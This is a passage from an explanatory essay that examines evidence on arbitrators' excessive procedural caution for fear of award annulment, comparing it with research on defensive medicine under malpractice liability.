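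The chapter on efficiency in the 2025 report raises the worry behind "due process paranoia", though it doesn't use the phrase, when it discusses procedures for dismissing hopeless claims or defences early. Almost half of respondents (49%) chose these procedures as one of the best ways to improve efficiency, but interviewees had significant concerns about due process, and some called on courts not to annul awards merely because a tribunal had dismissed a claim at an early stage. The worry came up again a year later at the 2026 London conference covered by SCC Online, where Phillipa Charles described a "real tension" between running a case efficiently and the concern that boldness will give grounds for a challenge.

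### How much can the surveys prove?

The surveys show that complaints about timid arbitrators have persisted. Respondents raised the problem unprompted in 2015 and again in 2018, in answer to open questions, and in 2025 people, including some arbitrators, were still asking for firmer arbitrators. The repetition is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because "due process paranoia" became a popular topic after 2015, and a catchy name makes a complaint easier to repeat. Some of the people who used the phrase in 2018 had probably picked it up from articles and conference panels.

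It is unclear how common the problem is. The findings about due process paranoia come from free-text answers and interviews, which can't show what share of arbitrators are too cautious, or even what share of users think so. Someone who didn't mention it may never have met it, or may have cared more about page limits. The 23% from 2025 doesn't show this either, because respondents could choose only one behaviour. A person who considers most arbitrators timid but most lawyers worse would have chosen an option about lawyers, while a person who finds most arbitrators firm could still have chosen passivity as the worst of a mild set of faults.

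The respondents were also volunteers, and people with a grievance about slow cases have more reason than others to answer. The 2015 questionnaire had 80 questions, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Survey Says* (2015), and that length must have put off anyone with only a passing interest. The mix of respondents also changed between editions. Counsel in private practice fell from 47% of respondents in 2018 to 43% in 2021 and 35% in 2025, while full-time arbitrators rose from 10% to 15% and then 17%. Since the two groups blame each other, this shift could change the results even if arbitrators behaved as before. The questions changed too, so the four surveys can't show whether arbitrators are getting bolder.

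Counsel's views are hard to rely on in any case, because counsel make the requests that they criticise arbitrators for granting. If both lawyers in the production-line dispute filled in a questionnaire, the customer's lawyer might call the arbitrator timid for granting the extension, while the manufacturer's lawyer might call the arbitrator fair for the same decision.

A poll question can assume that a problem exists. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb, 2021) reported a poll at a 2021 event on the "disease" of due process paranoia, where the audience had to choose who was to blame for it. Arbitrators got 35% of the votes and counsel 8%. Anyone who doubted that the disease existed could only answer that nobody was to blame.

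Asking arbitrators what they do avoids some of these problems. *The Arbitrator Survey* (Sussman, 2016) reports answers from 401 arbitrators, 79% of them American, to an email survey conducted between October 2012 and February 2013. Sussman asked how often they exclude evidence they would consider inadmissible outside arbitration. About 34% never did, and another 55% did so around a quarter of the time. She also asked how often they had ended a case, or removed a significant claim or defence from it, by ruling for a party on a preliminary issue other than jurisdiction or damages. About 70% had done so five times or fewer, although more than half of the respondents had sat on over 50 cases.

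These answers are consistent with arbitrators being cautious, but they don't show that the caution is mistaken. Arbitrators generally don't have to follow the courts' rules of evidence, and the survey doesn't show how many of the requests for an early ruling deserved to succeed. Sussman suggests that arbitrators may let evidence in because they fear a challenge, because they want the parties to see the hearing as fair, or because they are confident they can disregard evidence they don't trust.

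That confidence may be misplaced. Sussman cites an experiment in which some judges saw a confidential document that badly damaged the plaintiff's case. Three quarters of them ruled that it was privileged and excluded it. Only 29% of those who excluded it found for the plaintiff, compared with 55% of judges who had never seen it. If arbitrators are similar, letting in doubtful evidence to avoid a challenge can change who wins.

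A better survey would ask arbitrators whether, in their most recent case, they granted any request they would have refused if nobody could challenge the award. It would still miss arbitrators who don't recognise their own caution, and those unwilling to admit, even anonymously, that they had given in to pressure from a party.

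## How often do courts overturn arbitrators for being too firm?

Arbitration users interviewed in 2015 thought that successful challenges were too rare to justify arbitrators' caution. Rémy Gerbay, an arbitration lawyer, checked this against English court decisions in a 2016 article for the Kluwer Arbitration Blog. England's Arbitration Act 1996 requires a tribunal to act fairly and to give each party a reasonable opportunity to put its case. Gerbay reviewed the more than 110 reported decisions that had cited this duty since 1996 and found none in which a court had set aside an award because the tribunal had managed the case too firmly.

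Judges upheld some drastic decisions. In *TAG Wealth Management v West* (2008), the arbitrator had dismissed a claim because the claimant had delayed the exchange of documents by five years. In *Konkola Copper Mines v U&M Mining Zambia* (2014), the tribunal had refused to postpone a hearing and held it without one of the parties, which had received fair notice.

*Bromley Park Garden Estates v Mallen* (2009) is closer to the production-line dispute. One party missed the deadline for its written reply because it wouldn't file until it had seen certain documents. The judge found nothing unfair in the arbitrator's insistence on the date. According to *Annulment of arbitral awards by state court* (2018), the International Bar Association Arbitration Committee's survey of case law in 13 jurisdictions, the judge added that the party would have missed the deadline even with another 14 days.

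English courts did set aside awards for unfairness in this period, but for different reasons. Most often, the arbitrators had based the award on something the parties had no chance to discuss. In other cases, they had departed without warning from the procedure they had set.

Recent cases fit this pattern. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Challenges and appeals to arbitral awards* (2025) describes three successful English challenges for serious irregularity from early 2025. One tribunal rejected claims over a botched ship repair using an argument that nobody had made. Another failed to address Kazakhstan's main argument about whether it had caused the losses claimed, and the third failed to apply the English time limit for bringing a claim. Watson Farley & Williams report a 2025 case in Singapore's Court of Appeal about an award in which 212 of the 451 paragraphs came from two earlier awards in related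 cases. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Natural Justice and Infra Petita Challenges* cites the case as one that met the high threshold for annulment.

In a 2026 dispute about eggs, a court came closer to penalizing an arbitrator for firmness. According to Hicks (2026), in *Statistics for Arbitration Act applications & two successful challenges under Section 68*, the arbitrator ordered a buyer, Stonegate, to pay damages for breaching an unwritten term of its contract with a farm. Neither side had argued that the term existed. When Stonegate asked for an explanation, the arbitrator gave its lawyers one clear working day to address the law on unwritten terms. They couldn't meet the deadline because of other commitments, so the arbitrator ruled without them, remarking that the matter could not "drift just because counsel is unavailable". The judge sent the award back. The decisive fault was the surprise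 term, which was already in the award before the arbitrator set the short deadline, but a nervous arbitrator could easily read the case as a warning against short deadlines.

Granting extensions would not have prevented any of these failures. An arbitrator can better protect an award by answering every important argument and asking the parties about any point they seem to have missed.

### What are the success rates?

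There is no official English figure for how often parties succeed in complaining that a tribunal was too firm. The nearest figures cover all applications alleging serious irregularity, which includes fraud and issues the tribunal ignored as well as unfair hearings. CMS's *England* (2026) puts the average annual success rate of these applications at 4% over the six court years from 2018–19 to 2023–24, and at zero in the last three.

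Those zeros are unreliable because the court published its figures before it had decided many of the applications. Mondaq's *Commercial Court releases its arbitration statistics* shows that 31 of the 40 applications from 2021–22 were still pending at that point. According to Conventus Law, the court at first recorded no successes among 37 applications for 2023–24, with 20 still pending. A year later, Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (2026) listed 39 applications for 2023–24 and described eight as partially successful. Those eight are about a fifth of all the applications, and more than half of the 15 listed as partially successful, unsuccessful or dismissed.

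The two reports are hard to reconcile, since the earlier one lists seven applications dismissed without a hearing and the later one lists only one. The figure of eight may need correcting too. Still, that figure is a good reason to distrust the claim that English courts almost never accept such complaints. The newest figures, for 2024–25, show no successes among 48 applications, but 26 are still pending.

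In Switzerland, one court hears all challenges to international awards, and about 7% succeed on average, according to Daily Jus' *2024 Arbitration Year in Review* (2025). Only one of the 31 applications the court decided in 2025 succeeded, according to Risso and Botello León's *2025 Arbitration Year In Review* (2026). That case concerned whether a sports tribunal had jurisdiction, so the court overturned no award for unfair procedure that year. Clyde & Co's *Setting Aside Arbitral Awards* (2024) gives a much higher rate for Singapore, about 20%.

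The Swiss and Singaporean percentages cover every ground of challenge, and success rates can differ greatly between grounds. *Judicial Oversight of International Arbitration in Switzerland*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, reports that the Swiss court heard 220 complaints between 1989 and 2019 that an award violated public policy, and accepted two. In a 2021 presentation, the arbitrator Markus Schifferl said that only one of 112 due process challenges in England had succeeded, but he gave no source. His figure is hard to reconcile with Gerbay, who found "no shortage" of awards set aside because the tribunal had breached its duty of fairness.

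All these rates are shares of challenged awards. The share of all awards that courts overturn must be lower, because many losing parties never go to court. Nobody can calculate that share for England, since most arbitral institutions don't publish how many awards they issue. An arbitrator in Singapore who reads the 20% as the chance that a court will overturn their next award is seriously overestimating the risk.

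### Would bolder decisions survive too?

Courts can review only the firm decisions that tribunals actually make, which weakens Gerbay's conclusion that arbitrators in England could safely be firmer. If most tribunals are cautious, they refuse only the worst requests, and judges naturally uphold those refusals. An arbitrator who dismisses a claim after five years of delay has been very patient, so a court's approval of that dismissal is little evidence that it would approve one after five months. Bolder arbitrators would refuse more requests that deserved to succeed, and the courts might overturn a larger share of their refusals.

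The evidence is also limited because not all of the 110 decisions concerned firm case management. Gerbay names ten cases in which a party challenged a firm decision and lost. If courts overturned one in ten of the firm decisions challenged before them, the chance that they would uphold ten in a row would be about 35% (0.9^10). These ten cases are therefore compatible with a failure rate that would worry many arbitrators.

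Hopeless challenges also distort the success rate by lowering it. Norton Rose Fulbright remarks that losing parties "cannot help themselves" and go to court despite formidable odds. A party with a serious complaint therefore has a better chance than the average suggests.

The judges' reasoning supports Gerbay better than his count does, because it doesn't depend on how timid tribunals usually are. In a 2009 shipping case included in the IBA survey, the judge accepted that the tribunal had given one side no chance to question the other's witnesses on a particular point. This was an irregularity, but the judge upheld the award because the tribunal was entitled to conclude that the questioning would have made no difference. A court can overturn an award for a procedural mistake only if the mistake caused substantial injustice, so the manufacturer would have to show both that the refusal was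 unfair and that the missing expert report gave it a reasonably arguable case for a different result. As the judge in the egg dispute made clear, it wouldn't have to prove that the report would have changed the arbitrator's mind.

### Courts abroad, and challenges that fail

The IBA survey found that courts in all 13 jurisdictions, including China, Brazil, England and Switzerland, rarely set aside awards on procedural grounds alone, though it does contain exceptions. In 2007 a court in São Paulo annulled an award because the tribunal had refused to hear witnesses whom a party had listed in advance. Brazilian courts rejected at least five similar complaints between 2013 and 2017. In England, the court in *Chilton v Saga Holidays* (1986) ruled against an arbitrator who had stopped one party's lawyer from questioning an opponent who had no lawyer. That case predates the 1996 Act, so it falls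 outside Gerbay's review.

Most of the world's international arbitrations take place in those 13 jurisdictions, but the winner may have to collect the money somewhere else. *Due Process Paranoia (Part 2)*, by Gerbay and Badar Al Raisi on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, covers attempts to stop English courts from enforcing foreign awards. The courts refused enforcement in six of the 26 relevant judgments, but never because a tribunal had been too firm. The closest case concerned a gravely ill man who missed a hearing abroad at which the other side first accused him of fraud.

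English judges are a poor guide, though, to how a court will treat an award against a state company or a large employer in its own country. An arbitrator who knows that the manufacturer keeps its assets where the courts are unpredictable may have good reason to grant the three weeks, and Gerbay's findings can't show that this arbitrator is paranoid.

Even a challenge that fails takes time. *International Arbitration and Setting Aside Proceedings in Switzerland*, a 2007 analysis, found that proceedings before the Swiss court lasted just under five months on average, which is quick by international standards. In England, six of the applications from 2023–24 were still pending when the court published its next annual report. While a challenge is pending, the winner may be waiting for payment, and the arbitrator's conduct may be discussed in open court.

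Arbitrators who fear a successful challenge may exaggerate the damage it does. In all three English challenges that succeeded in early 2025, the judge sent the award back to the tribunal to reconsider, which is the usual remedy. The parties may then have to reargue one issue instead of the whole dispute, though even this can drag on. In the Kazakhstan case, the court had already sent the question of causation back in 2020, and the tribunal again failed to deal with it.

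### Do arbitrators give small risks too much weight?

*Prospect Theory and due process paranoia* (Metsch and Gerbay, 2020) offers a psychological explanation for arbitrators' excessive caution. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people actually choose between risky options. It holds that people tend to treat a very small chance as larger than it is, which helps explain why the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Metsch and Gerbay call this the "possibility effect" and argue that it leads arbitrators to overweight the risk of a successful challenge.

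Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for this distortion in 1992. Using their estimate for losses, a person facing a loss with probability p acts as though the probability were

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

Invented numbers for the production-line dispute illustrate the effect. Suppose the manufacturer has a 50% chance of losing the arbitration. If it loses, there is a 20% chance that it will challenge the award over the refused extension, and such a challenge has a 10% chance of success. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance that refusing the extension will lead to annulment. Suppose also that the parties would lose 100 weeks if the award were annulled.

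Refusing then carries an expected delay of one week (1% of 100 weeks), while granting the extension adds a certain delay of three weeks. An arbitrator who wants to save the parties time should refuse. But under the formula, the arbitrator treats the 1% risk as about 4%, so refusing feels like a four-week delay and the arbitrator grants the extension. The distortion lowers the risk of annulment above which the arbitrator gives way from 3% to about 0.7%.

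In this example, the arbitrator knows the true risk and still gives way. Gerbay hoped in 2016 that better data would correct a different mistake, the belief that courts annul awards more often than they do. Better data would still help here if the true risk turned out to be very small. At a risk of 0.1%, the formula gives a weight of about 0.8%, and the arbitrator would refuse.

An arbitrator might also grant the extension while weighing the odds perfectly. The customer is the one who waits, so an arbitrator who thought mainly of their own interests would give way at a risk far below 3%. The possibility effect also may not apply to veterans. In experiments that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, people who learned the odds from repeated experience, rather than from a description, tended to give rare events too little weight. An arbitrator who has issued 50 awards and never had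 one overturned might do the same.

Metsch and Gerbay apply a general theory to arbitrators, which is weaker evidence than an experiment on arbitrators would be. Franck, van Aaken and colleagues ran experiments on arbitrators' judgment and found that they generally performed at least as well as the national judges in earlier research, but that comparison doesn't show whether the threat of annulment changes arbitrators' decisions. Researchers could test this directly by giving arbitrators the same doubtful request for more time, telling them different odds of annulment, and comparing how often they refuse it.

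### When the tribunal does too little

Courts can also overturn awards made by passive tribunals. In *Federal Republic of Nigeria v Process & Industrial Developments Ltd* (2023), the English High Court set aside one of the largest arbitration awards ever made because of fraud. Nigeria had agreed in 2010 to supply gas to a plant that the company, P&ID, was to build. The plant was never built, and P&ID blamed Nigeria. In 2017 the tribunal awarded P&ID $6.6 billion, which had grown with interest to about $11 billion by the time of the judgment. Mr Justice Robin Knowles found that P&ID had bribed a Nigerian official, given the tribunal false evidence, and kept Nigeria's confidential legal documents during the arbitration.

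Nigeria's lawyers had also defended the case poorly, and the tribunal had largely let each side present its case as it chose. The judge asked whether the arbitrators should have intervened more when they could see how badly one side was doing. He did not find that they had stayed passive out of fear. They may have thought it was not their job to help a party whose lawyers were failing, and helping could have led P&ID to accuse them of bias. Their passivity was not the court's ground for annulling the award, although tougher questioning might have exposed the fraud earlier.

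The Dutch case *Rice Trading v Nidera* is closer to the usual worry about indulgent tribunals. According to a 2025 article on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the tribunal admitted new evidence late and then denied the other party a chance to respond to it. A court annulled the award, and an appeal court upheld the annulment. The article acknowledges that fear of a challenge did not cause the mistake, but a tribunal that feared one could make the same mistake. If the arbitrator in the production-line dispute lets the manufacturer file its report three weeks late, the customer will need time to answer it, and refusing that time would give the customer its own ground for a challenge.

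## What does defensive medicine show about the threat of being sued?

Researchers can check whether American doctors behave differently when the threat of being sued changes. For decades, members of the armed forces could not sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their spouses in the same hospital could. State legislatures have also repeatedly changed how much money an injured patient can win. Nobody has made a similar comparison of arbitrators with and without the threat of annulment.

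### Extra tests and unwanted patients

A surgeon who worries about lawsuits may order a scan she considers pointless so that nobody can later accuse her of missing something. Researchers call this assurance behaviour, and it includes unnecessary referrals, prescriptions and hospital stays. The same surgeon may turn away a frail patient who needs a risky operation, to avoid blame if it goes wrong, which is called avoidance behaviour. Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits* explains that avoidance also includes lasting changes to a doctor's practice, such as giving up a type of surgery.

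How doctors are paid can make avoidance worse. Chopard (2025), in *Liability law, Defensive medicine and Healthcare quality*, models providers who receive a fixed payment per patient and must compensate patients for any medical accident, even if nobody was careless. These providers may turn away most high-risk patients, who cost more to treat and are more likely to need compensation but bring in no extra money.

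Assurance adds care and avoidance removes it, so the two can cancel out in a hospital's total spending. This has caused a lot of trouble for researchers who use spending to measure defensive medicine.

### What doctors say

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that are often sued, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and emergency medicine. *Collateral Victims of Defensive Medical Practice* reports the main results, which the team published in 2005. About 93% of the doctors said they practised defensive medicine. Unnecessary imaging was one of the most common examples, at 43%, and 42% had restricted their practice, for instance by dropping procedures prone to complications.

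These doctors worked in specialties with an unusually high risk of being sued, and they were surveyed at an especially bad time. According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, several insurers had recently left Pennsylvania, and those that stayed had raised their premiums sharply. But surveys elsewhere have found similar results. In *Defensive medicine practices and workplace violence among physicians in tertiary healthcare settings*, a 2026 study of 340 doctors in Zagazig, Egypt, 95% said they had practised defensively at least once in their careers, and 80% said they had avoided high-risk patients.

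Such figures sound worse than they are, because a doctor is counted after a single defensive act. *Defensive medicine practices and attitudes toward malpractice among physicians in Jordan*, also from 2026, reports how often 211 doctors engaged in each defensive practice. Overall, 84% did something defensive at least sometimes. About 59% ordered unnecessary diagnostic tests at least sometimes, but only 19% did so usually or always. Only 9% used unnecessary invasive procedures at least sometimes.

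The doctors also have to identify their own motives. Someone who orders a doubtful scan may want to be thorough, satisfy the patient, do what colleagues do or earn a fee. A questionnaire about lawsuits brings lawsuits to mind, and many doctors would like the law to change in their favour, which gives them a reason to blame it. Fear of hurting someone would lead a doctor to order extra scans even if nobody could sue, and it is hard to separate from fear of a lawsuit. Emergency clinicians in Massachusetts feared legal action but feared harming patients more, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Perspectives of emergency clinicians about medical errors resulting in patient harm* (2022).

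Self-reports could also miss some defensive medicine. A doctor who first ordered a scan for fear of being sued may, after 20 years of ordering it, think of it as good practice. For these reasons, surveys are good evidence that many doctors feel threatened, but poor evidence of how much care the threat adds or removes.

### What happened when states limited damages

Many states have tried to calm doctors' fears by limiting what patients can win. The best-known measure caps noneconomic damages, which compensate for things like pain and suffering. Patients can still recover medical bills and lost wages.

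In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, Kessler and McClellan (1996) used these reforms as a test. They studied the records of all elderly patients covered by Medicare, the federal insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 or 1990. Some states changed their laws between those years. In states whose reforms directly reduced the pressure on doctors and hospitals, for example by capping damages, medical spending was 5 to 9% lower than it would otherwise have been. Deaths and complications hardly changed.

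Lower spending alone could mean that doctors had stopped giving useful care. But if patients also do no worse, some of the care was probably unnecessary, and fear of lawsuits is a plausible reason doctors had been providing it.

Later work has weakened this result. In the Cato Institute's *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited*, Paik, Black and Hyman re-examine the 1980s reforms. They find a similar drop in spending when they use statistical controls like Kessler and McClellan's, but the drop nearly disappears when they add more controls. In nine states that adopted damage caps between 2002 and 2005, they find no significant change in Medicare's spending on hospitals and a 4 to 5% rise in its spending on physicians' services.

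One explanation for this counterintuitive result is that caps reduced avoidance, so doctors became willing to take riskier patients and perform riskier procedures. Paik and colleagues can't confirm this, because their data cover how much Medicare spent but not what doctors did differently. In *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine*, Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black looked at individual patients and found mixed effects, which they think reflect a balance between assurance and avoidance that varies by procedure.

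The most recent review of this evidence, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, January 2026), covers more than 100 findings about caps and other reforms. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members would benefit from weaker liability, supported the work. Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that, on balance, caps on noneconomic damages reduce doctors' legal risk and overall spending without generally making patients worse off.

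Yet Courtemanche and Garuccio find no clear effect on diagnostic tests, the standard example of defensive medicine. Reforms in general also have no clear effect on childbirth, where ten findings show less use of intensive procedures such as caesareans, ten show more, and 30 show no detectable change. A finding of no detectable change can mean that a reform did nothing or that the study was too imprecise to tell, and Courtemanche and Garuccio admit that they often can't distinguish the two.

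Caps may be too weak a test. They reduce how much a successful patient receives, but an insurer normally pays that money, and the doctor still has to go through the lawsuit. A stronger test would be to see what doctors do when patients can't sue at all.

### Patients who could not sue

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses such a group from the US Military Health System, which covers service members, retirees and their families. Under a 1950 Supreme Court decision, active-duty patients could not sue over careless treatment by military doctors on a base. They could sue if they were treated in a civilian hospital, and all other patients could sue in either setting.

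| Patient | In a military hospital | In a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Could not sue | Could sue |
| Retiree or family member | Could sue | Could sue |

Military hospitals differ from civilian ones in many ways besides immunity, so comparing only their active-duty patients would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber used the other patients to remove those differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating an active-duty patient costs $9,000 in a military hospital and $10,000 in a civilian one, while treating a family member costs $9,500 and $10,000. Family members could sue in both places, so their $500 gap must come from other differences between the hospitals. Subtracting it from the $1,000 gap for active-duty patients leaves $500, which is the estimated effect of immunity.

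But patients may choose their hospital, and if the sickest active-duty patients went to civilian specialists, civilian hospitals would look more expensive for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber therefore also used the closure of military hospitals. Their appendix lists 15 that closed between 2003 and 2013, many of which became outpatient clinics. Closing a base hospital made hospital stays by people living within 40 miles of it 23% less likely to be in a military hospital.

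When a military hospital closed, some active-duty patients had to move from there, where they couldn't sue, to a civilian hospital, where they could. Their families changed hospitals too, but could sue at either. In the year after a closure, treatment of active-duty patients became more intensive relative to that of their families. The quality of civilian hospitals alone can't easily explain this, since it should have affected both groups.

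Both methods gave roughly the same answer. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, with diagnostic testing 22% lower. Doctors did order fewer tests, then, once the threat of a lawsuit disappeared completely. Frakes and Gruber also repeated the analysis for conditions that people can't put off, since these patients have less opportunity to shop around. They identified these conditions by how many patients arrived at weekends, and still found a reduction of about 2 to 4%.

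Frakes and Gruber found no measurable harm to patients from the lighter treatment, based on deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents in hospital. This is reassuring, but serious harm was rare among these fairly young and healthy patients. Fewer than one in 200 stays ended in death within 90 days. If immunity had raised that death rate by 5%, it would have meant roughly one extra death in every 4,250 stays, which even a large study could miss. Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive" in the published paper.

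Military doctors are also more likely than others to earn a salary, so they gain less from ordering tests. Fear of lawsuits might have a larger or smaller effect on doctors who are paid for each test. The military doctors treated both patients who could sue and patients who could not. If they kept the same habits for everyone, the comparison would understate the effect of full immunity.

Gruber concludes in *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs* (2018) that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on American health spending. The 5% figure supports both conclusions. A reader of the Pennsylvania survey might expect a much higher figure, but 93% of doctors could easily practise defensively now and then without adding more than 5% to spending.

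Researchers may not get such a clear comparison again. According to GovInfo, a 2020 defence law lets service members seek compensation for malpractice in certain military facilities. They do this through an administrative claim rather than a lawsuit, but such a claim may still worry a doctor. The study's data end in 2013, before the law changed.

### When fear leads to less treatment

*Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020), a companion study, applied the same approach to childbirth. Many people assume that obstetricians perform caesareans to protect themselves, since a family may sue if a baby is injured during a difficult natural birth. If that were the main effect of the threat of being sued, immunity would reduce caesareans.

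Immunity from lawsuits appears to have increased caesareans. MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"* reports that the study covered about a million births in military families between 2003 and 2013, and that caesareans were about 4% more common when doctors had immunity. Because different mothers may choose different hospitals, Frakes and Gruber compared births to the same mother, and again used hospital closures. They found no measurable harm to patients from the extra operations.

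So the threat of a lawsuit had been deterring doctors from performing caesareans. A caesarean is major surgery and can injure the mother, whereas an unnecessary blood test rarely injures anyone. Gruber thinks this deterrent may even be useful, because American doctors effectively earn more for a caesarean and so have a reason to perform too many. That argument applies better to civilian doctors than to salaried military doctors, whose reasons for operating more under immunity are less clear.

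The wider evidence on caesareans is mixed. Among the studies that Courtemanche and Garuccio review, one by Currie and MacLeod also found more caesareans after states capped damages, while two others found fewer among mothers whose pregnancies were not high-risk. Defensive surgery may be easiest to detect in these mothers, because a caesarean is often the right treatment in a high-risk pregnancy. An obstetrician can be sued for operating too late, which encourages caesareans, or for operating badly, which discourages them.

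### What are doctors afraid of?

Because insurance covers the damages, doctors mainly stand to lose time, peace of mind and reputation. Premiums are seldom a burden either. Carroll, Cutler and Jena explain in *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (2021) that premiums have traditionally not risen with a doctor's own claims record, and that hospitals usually pay them for the doctors who work there. A claim takes up about three to five working days of a doctor's time, and claims against the emergency doctors in the study lasted more than two years on average.

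Damage caps do little about any of this, and doctors seem to know it, or perhaps don't know that the law has changed. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work by Emily Carrier and others showing that doctors' sense of their legal risk is only weakly related to their state's law. Carrier's team later compared the billing records of doctors who worried more and less about malpractice (Insurance Journal, 2013). They found that defensive medicine was associated with doctors' perceptions, not with damage caps (Schneider, *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps*).

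The economists Amitabh Chandra, Anupam Jena and Seth Seabury had argued that defensive medicine cost relatively little, because states that reformed their laws saved only 2 to 5% of health spending. They changed their minds partly because reforms had, as they wrote in 2013, "done little to change physicians' perceptions of the risk of being sued" (MDedge, *Second thought*). If doctors are just as frightened after a reform as before it, a study of the reform will underestimate the effect of fear.

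But comparing worried doctors with calm ones can mislead, because an anxious person may order more tests and also worry more about lawsuits, without the worry causing the tests. *Malpractice claim fears and the costs of treating Medicare patients* estimates from such comparisons that defensive medicine accounts for 8 to 20% of the cost of treating Medicare patients. The 20% figure is for a hypothetical case in which doctors have no malpractice fears. Removing the right to sue from military patients saved only about 5%. Both estimates could be right, since the patients and the kinds of care were different, but the larger one probably includes some caution that isn't caused by fear of lawsuits.

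Carroll and colleagues avoided the problem by following the same doctors before and after an accusation. They linked malpractice complaints to hospital records for emergency doctors in Florida, a quarter of whom were accused during the eight years of the study. The average complaint came more than a year after the injury, so its timing was largely unpredictable. They then compared each accused doctor with similar doctors who had not been accused.

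Accused doctors went on to handle 9% fewer patients and spend 5% more on each, partly through more laboratory tests and scans. Together, these changes reduce an accused doctor's total spending by about 4% (0.91 × 1.05 ≈ 0.96). That total is a misleading measure of how accusations affect spending, because other doctors treat the patients the accused doctor no longer sees. Carroll and colleagues estimate that accusations raise emergency spending overall by about 1%.

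The pattern of extra spending is good evidence for the fear of trouble described earlier, in which an overseer dreads a challenge even when it will fail. If doctors had been learning from a mistake, a doctor accused over a pregnant patient should mainly have become more careful with pregnant patients. Instead, accused doctors did more for everyone, including care that other researchers consider low-value. They also reacted about as strongly to accusations that the patient later dropped as to those that ended in a payment.

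Research from China has found mostly similar results. *Fear and Defensive Medicine* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) linked insurance claims to malpractice lawsuits in one city. After a lawsuit, doctors ordered more tests, turned away high-risk patients and operated less, and their patients did no better. Doctors in departments not named in the lawsuit reacted too, and it made little difference whether the hospital won or lost. Doctors reacted far more strongly to a nonfatal assault on a colleague than to a lawsuit, which suggests that emotion matters more here than money.

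These effects disappeared within ten weeks, whereas the Florida doctors were still seeing fewer patients long afterwards. This may be because the Florida doctors had been accused themselves, while many of the Chinese doctors were reacting to accusations against others. Winning may also matter more than Fang and colleagues found. Kim and Li (2024) report that after litigation, Chinese hospitals ordered more MRI scans that found nothing wrong, and that the increase was larger in hospitals that had lost.

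### Does the threat also prevent injuries?

Liability is meant to discourage carelessness, though the evidence so far makes it look like a nuisance. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) tested whether it has that effect. They compared changes in patient safety in Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas, which adopted caps on noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005, with changes in other states. They measured safety using the government's Patient Safety Indicators, which count injuries in hospital that good care should usually prevent.

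Preventable injuries became more common after the caps. Zabinski and Black, quoted by Relias Media, describe a gradual relaxation of care. Errors that often lead to a lawsuit increased, such as leaving an object inside a patient after surgery, and so did errors that rarely do, such as infections from a tube in a large vein. The rise in both kinds could mean that hospitals had become less strict about safety in general. It could also mean that something besides the caps was changing in those five states, although the comparison with other states should make that less likely.

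The increase was in certain non-fatal injuries, according to a summary by Zabinski's employer, a consulting firm. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that the study found no detectable effect on deaths after hospitalisation. They also cite an earlier study in which deaths from medical and surgical complications rose after caps, but most of the research they cover finds no change in patients' outcomes. There is therefore real but limited evidence that liability prevents injuries, which the studies of wasteful tests leave out.

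Weaker liability was followed by more injuries in five states, but complete immunity from suits by active-duty patients did no measurable harm in military hospitals. One possible reason is that retirees and families could still sue those hospitals. A hospital can't limit general precautions, such as counting surgical sponges, to the patients who can sue, so it would have kept them and active-duty patients would have benefited. A cap on damages weakens the threat from every patient at once. If this is right, the military results show what happens when a few patients lose the right to sue, and are weaker evidence about abolishing it for everyone.

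What the law demands of doctors may matter more than how much they might have to pay. A study by Frakes and Jena, which Courtemanche and Garuccio include, found that higher malpractice standards reduced injuries to mothers and preventable complications in areas where care had been poor. It found no effect in areas where care was already good, so the standards worked roughly as a sensible threat should.

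### How far does this apply to overseers?

Most of these doctors were choosing what to do themselves, not ruling on somebody's request, so the studies can't show that fear makes overseers give way. But fear moves both doctors and overseers towards the decision that is hardest to attack afterwards. In diagnosis, that is usually another test, because a patient has more reason to sue over a missed tumour than over an unnecessary scan that took an afternoon. In surgery, it may be doing nothing. In the production-line dispute, it is granting the manufacturer three more weeks.

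Extra care does seem to protect doctors from lawsuits. USC Schaeffer Center's *Why Do So Many Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* reports that doctors who spent more in one year were substantially less likely to be sued in the next. Some of them may have been better or more careful doctors. But if the extra tests do prevent lawsuits, telling doctors that their fears are irrational won't persuade them to stop ordering those tests.

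Doctors prescribing antibiotics are closer to the arbitrator's position than doctors deciding on scans or heart surgery, because patients sometimes ask for antibiotics they don't need. Panthöfer (2022), a study in Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, found that doctors prescribed fewer antibiotics after states capped damages, and that hospital admissions for conditions that antibiotics can prevent did not detectably rise. One would expect this result whether doctors had been giving in to patients they feared or prescribing out of their own caution, without anyone asking. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know which patients had requested the drug and what the doctor thought of the request.

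The size of the effect doesn't carry over either. The 5% figure from military hospitals depends on how doctors are paid, how ill their patients are and how often American patients sue. There is no reason to expect the same figure for arbitrators, let alone for officials who review an AI system's recommendations.

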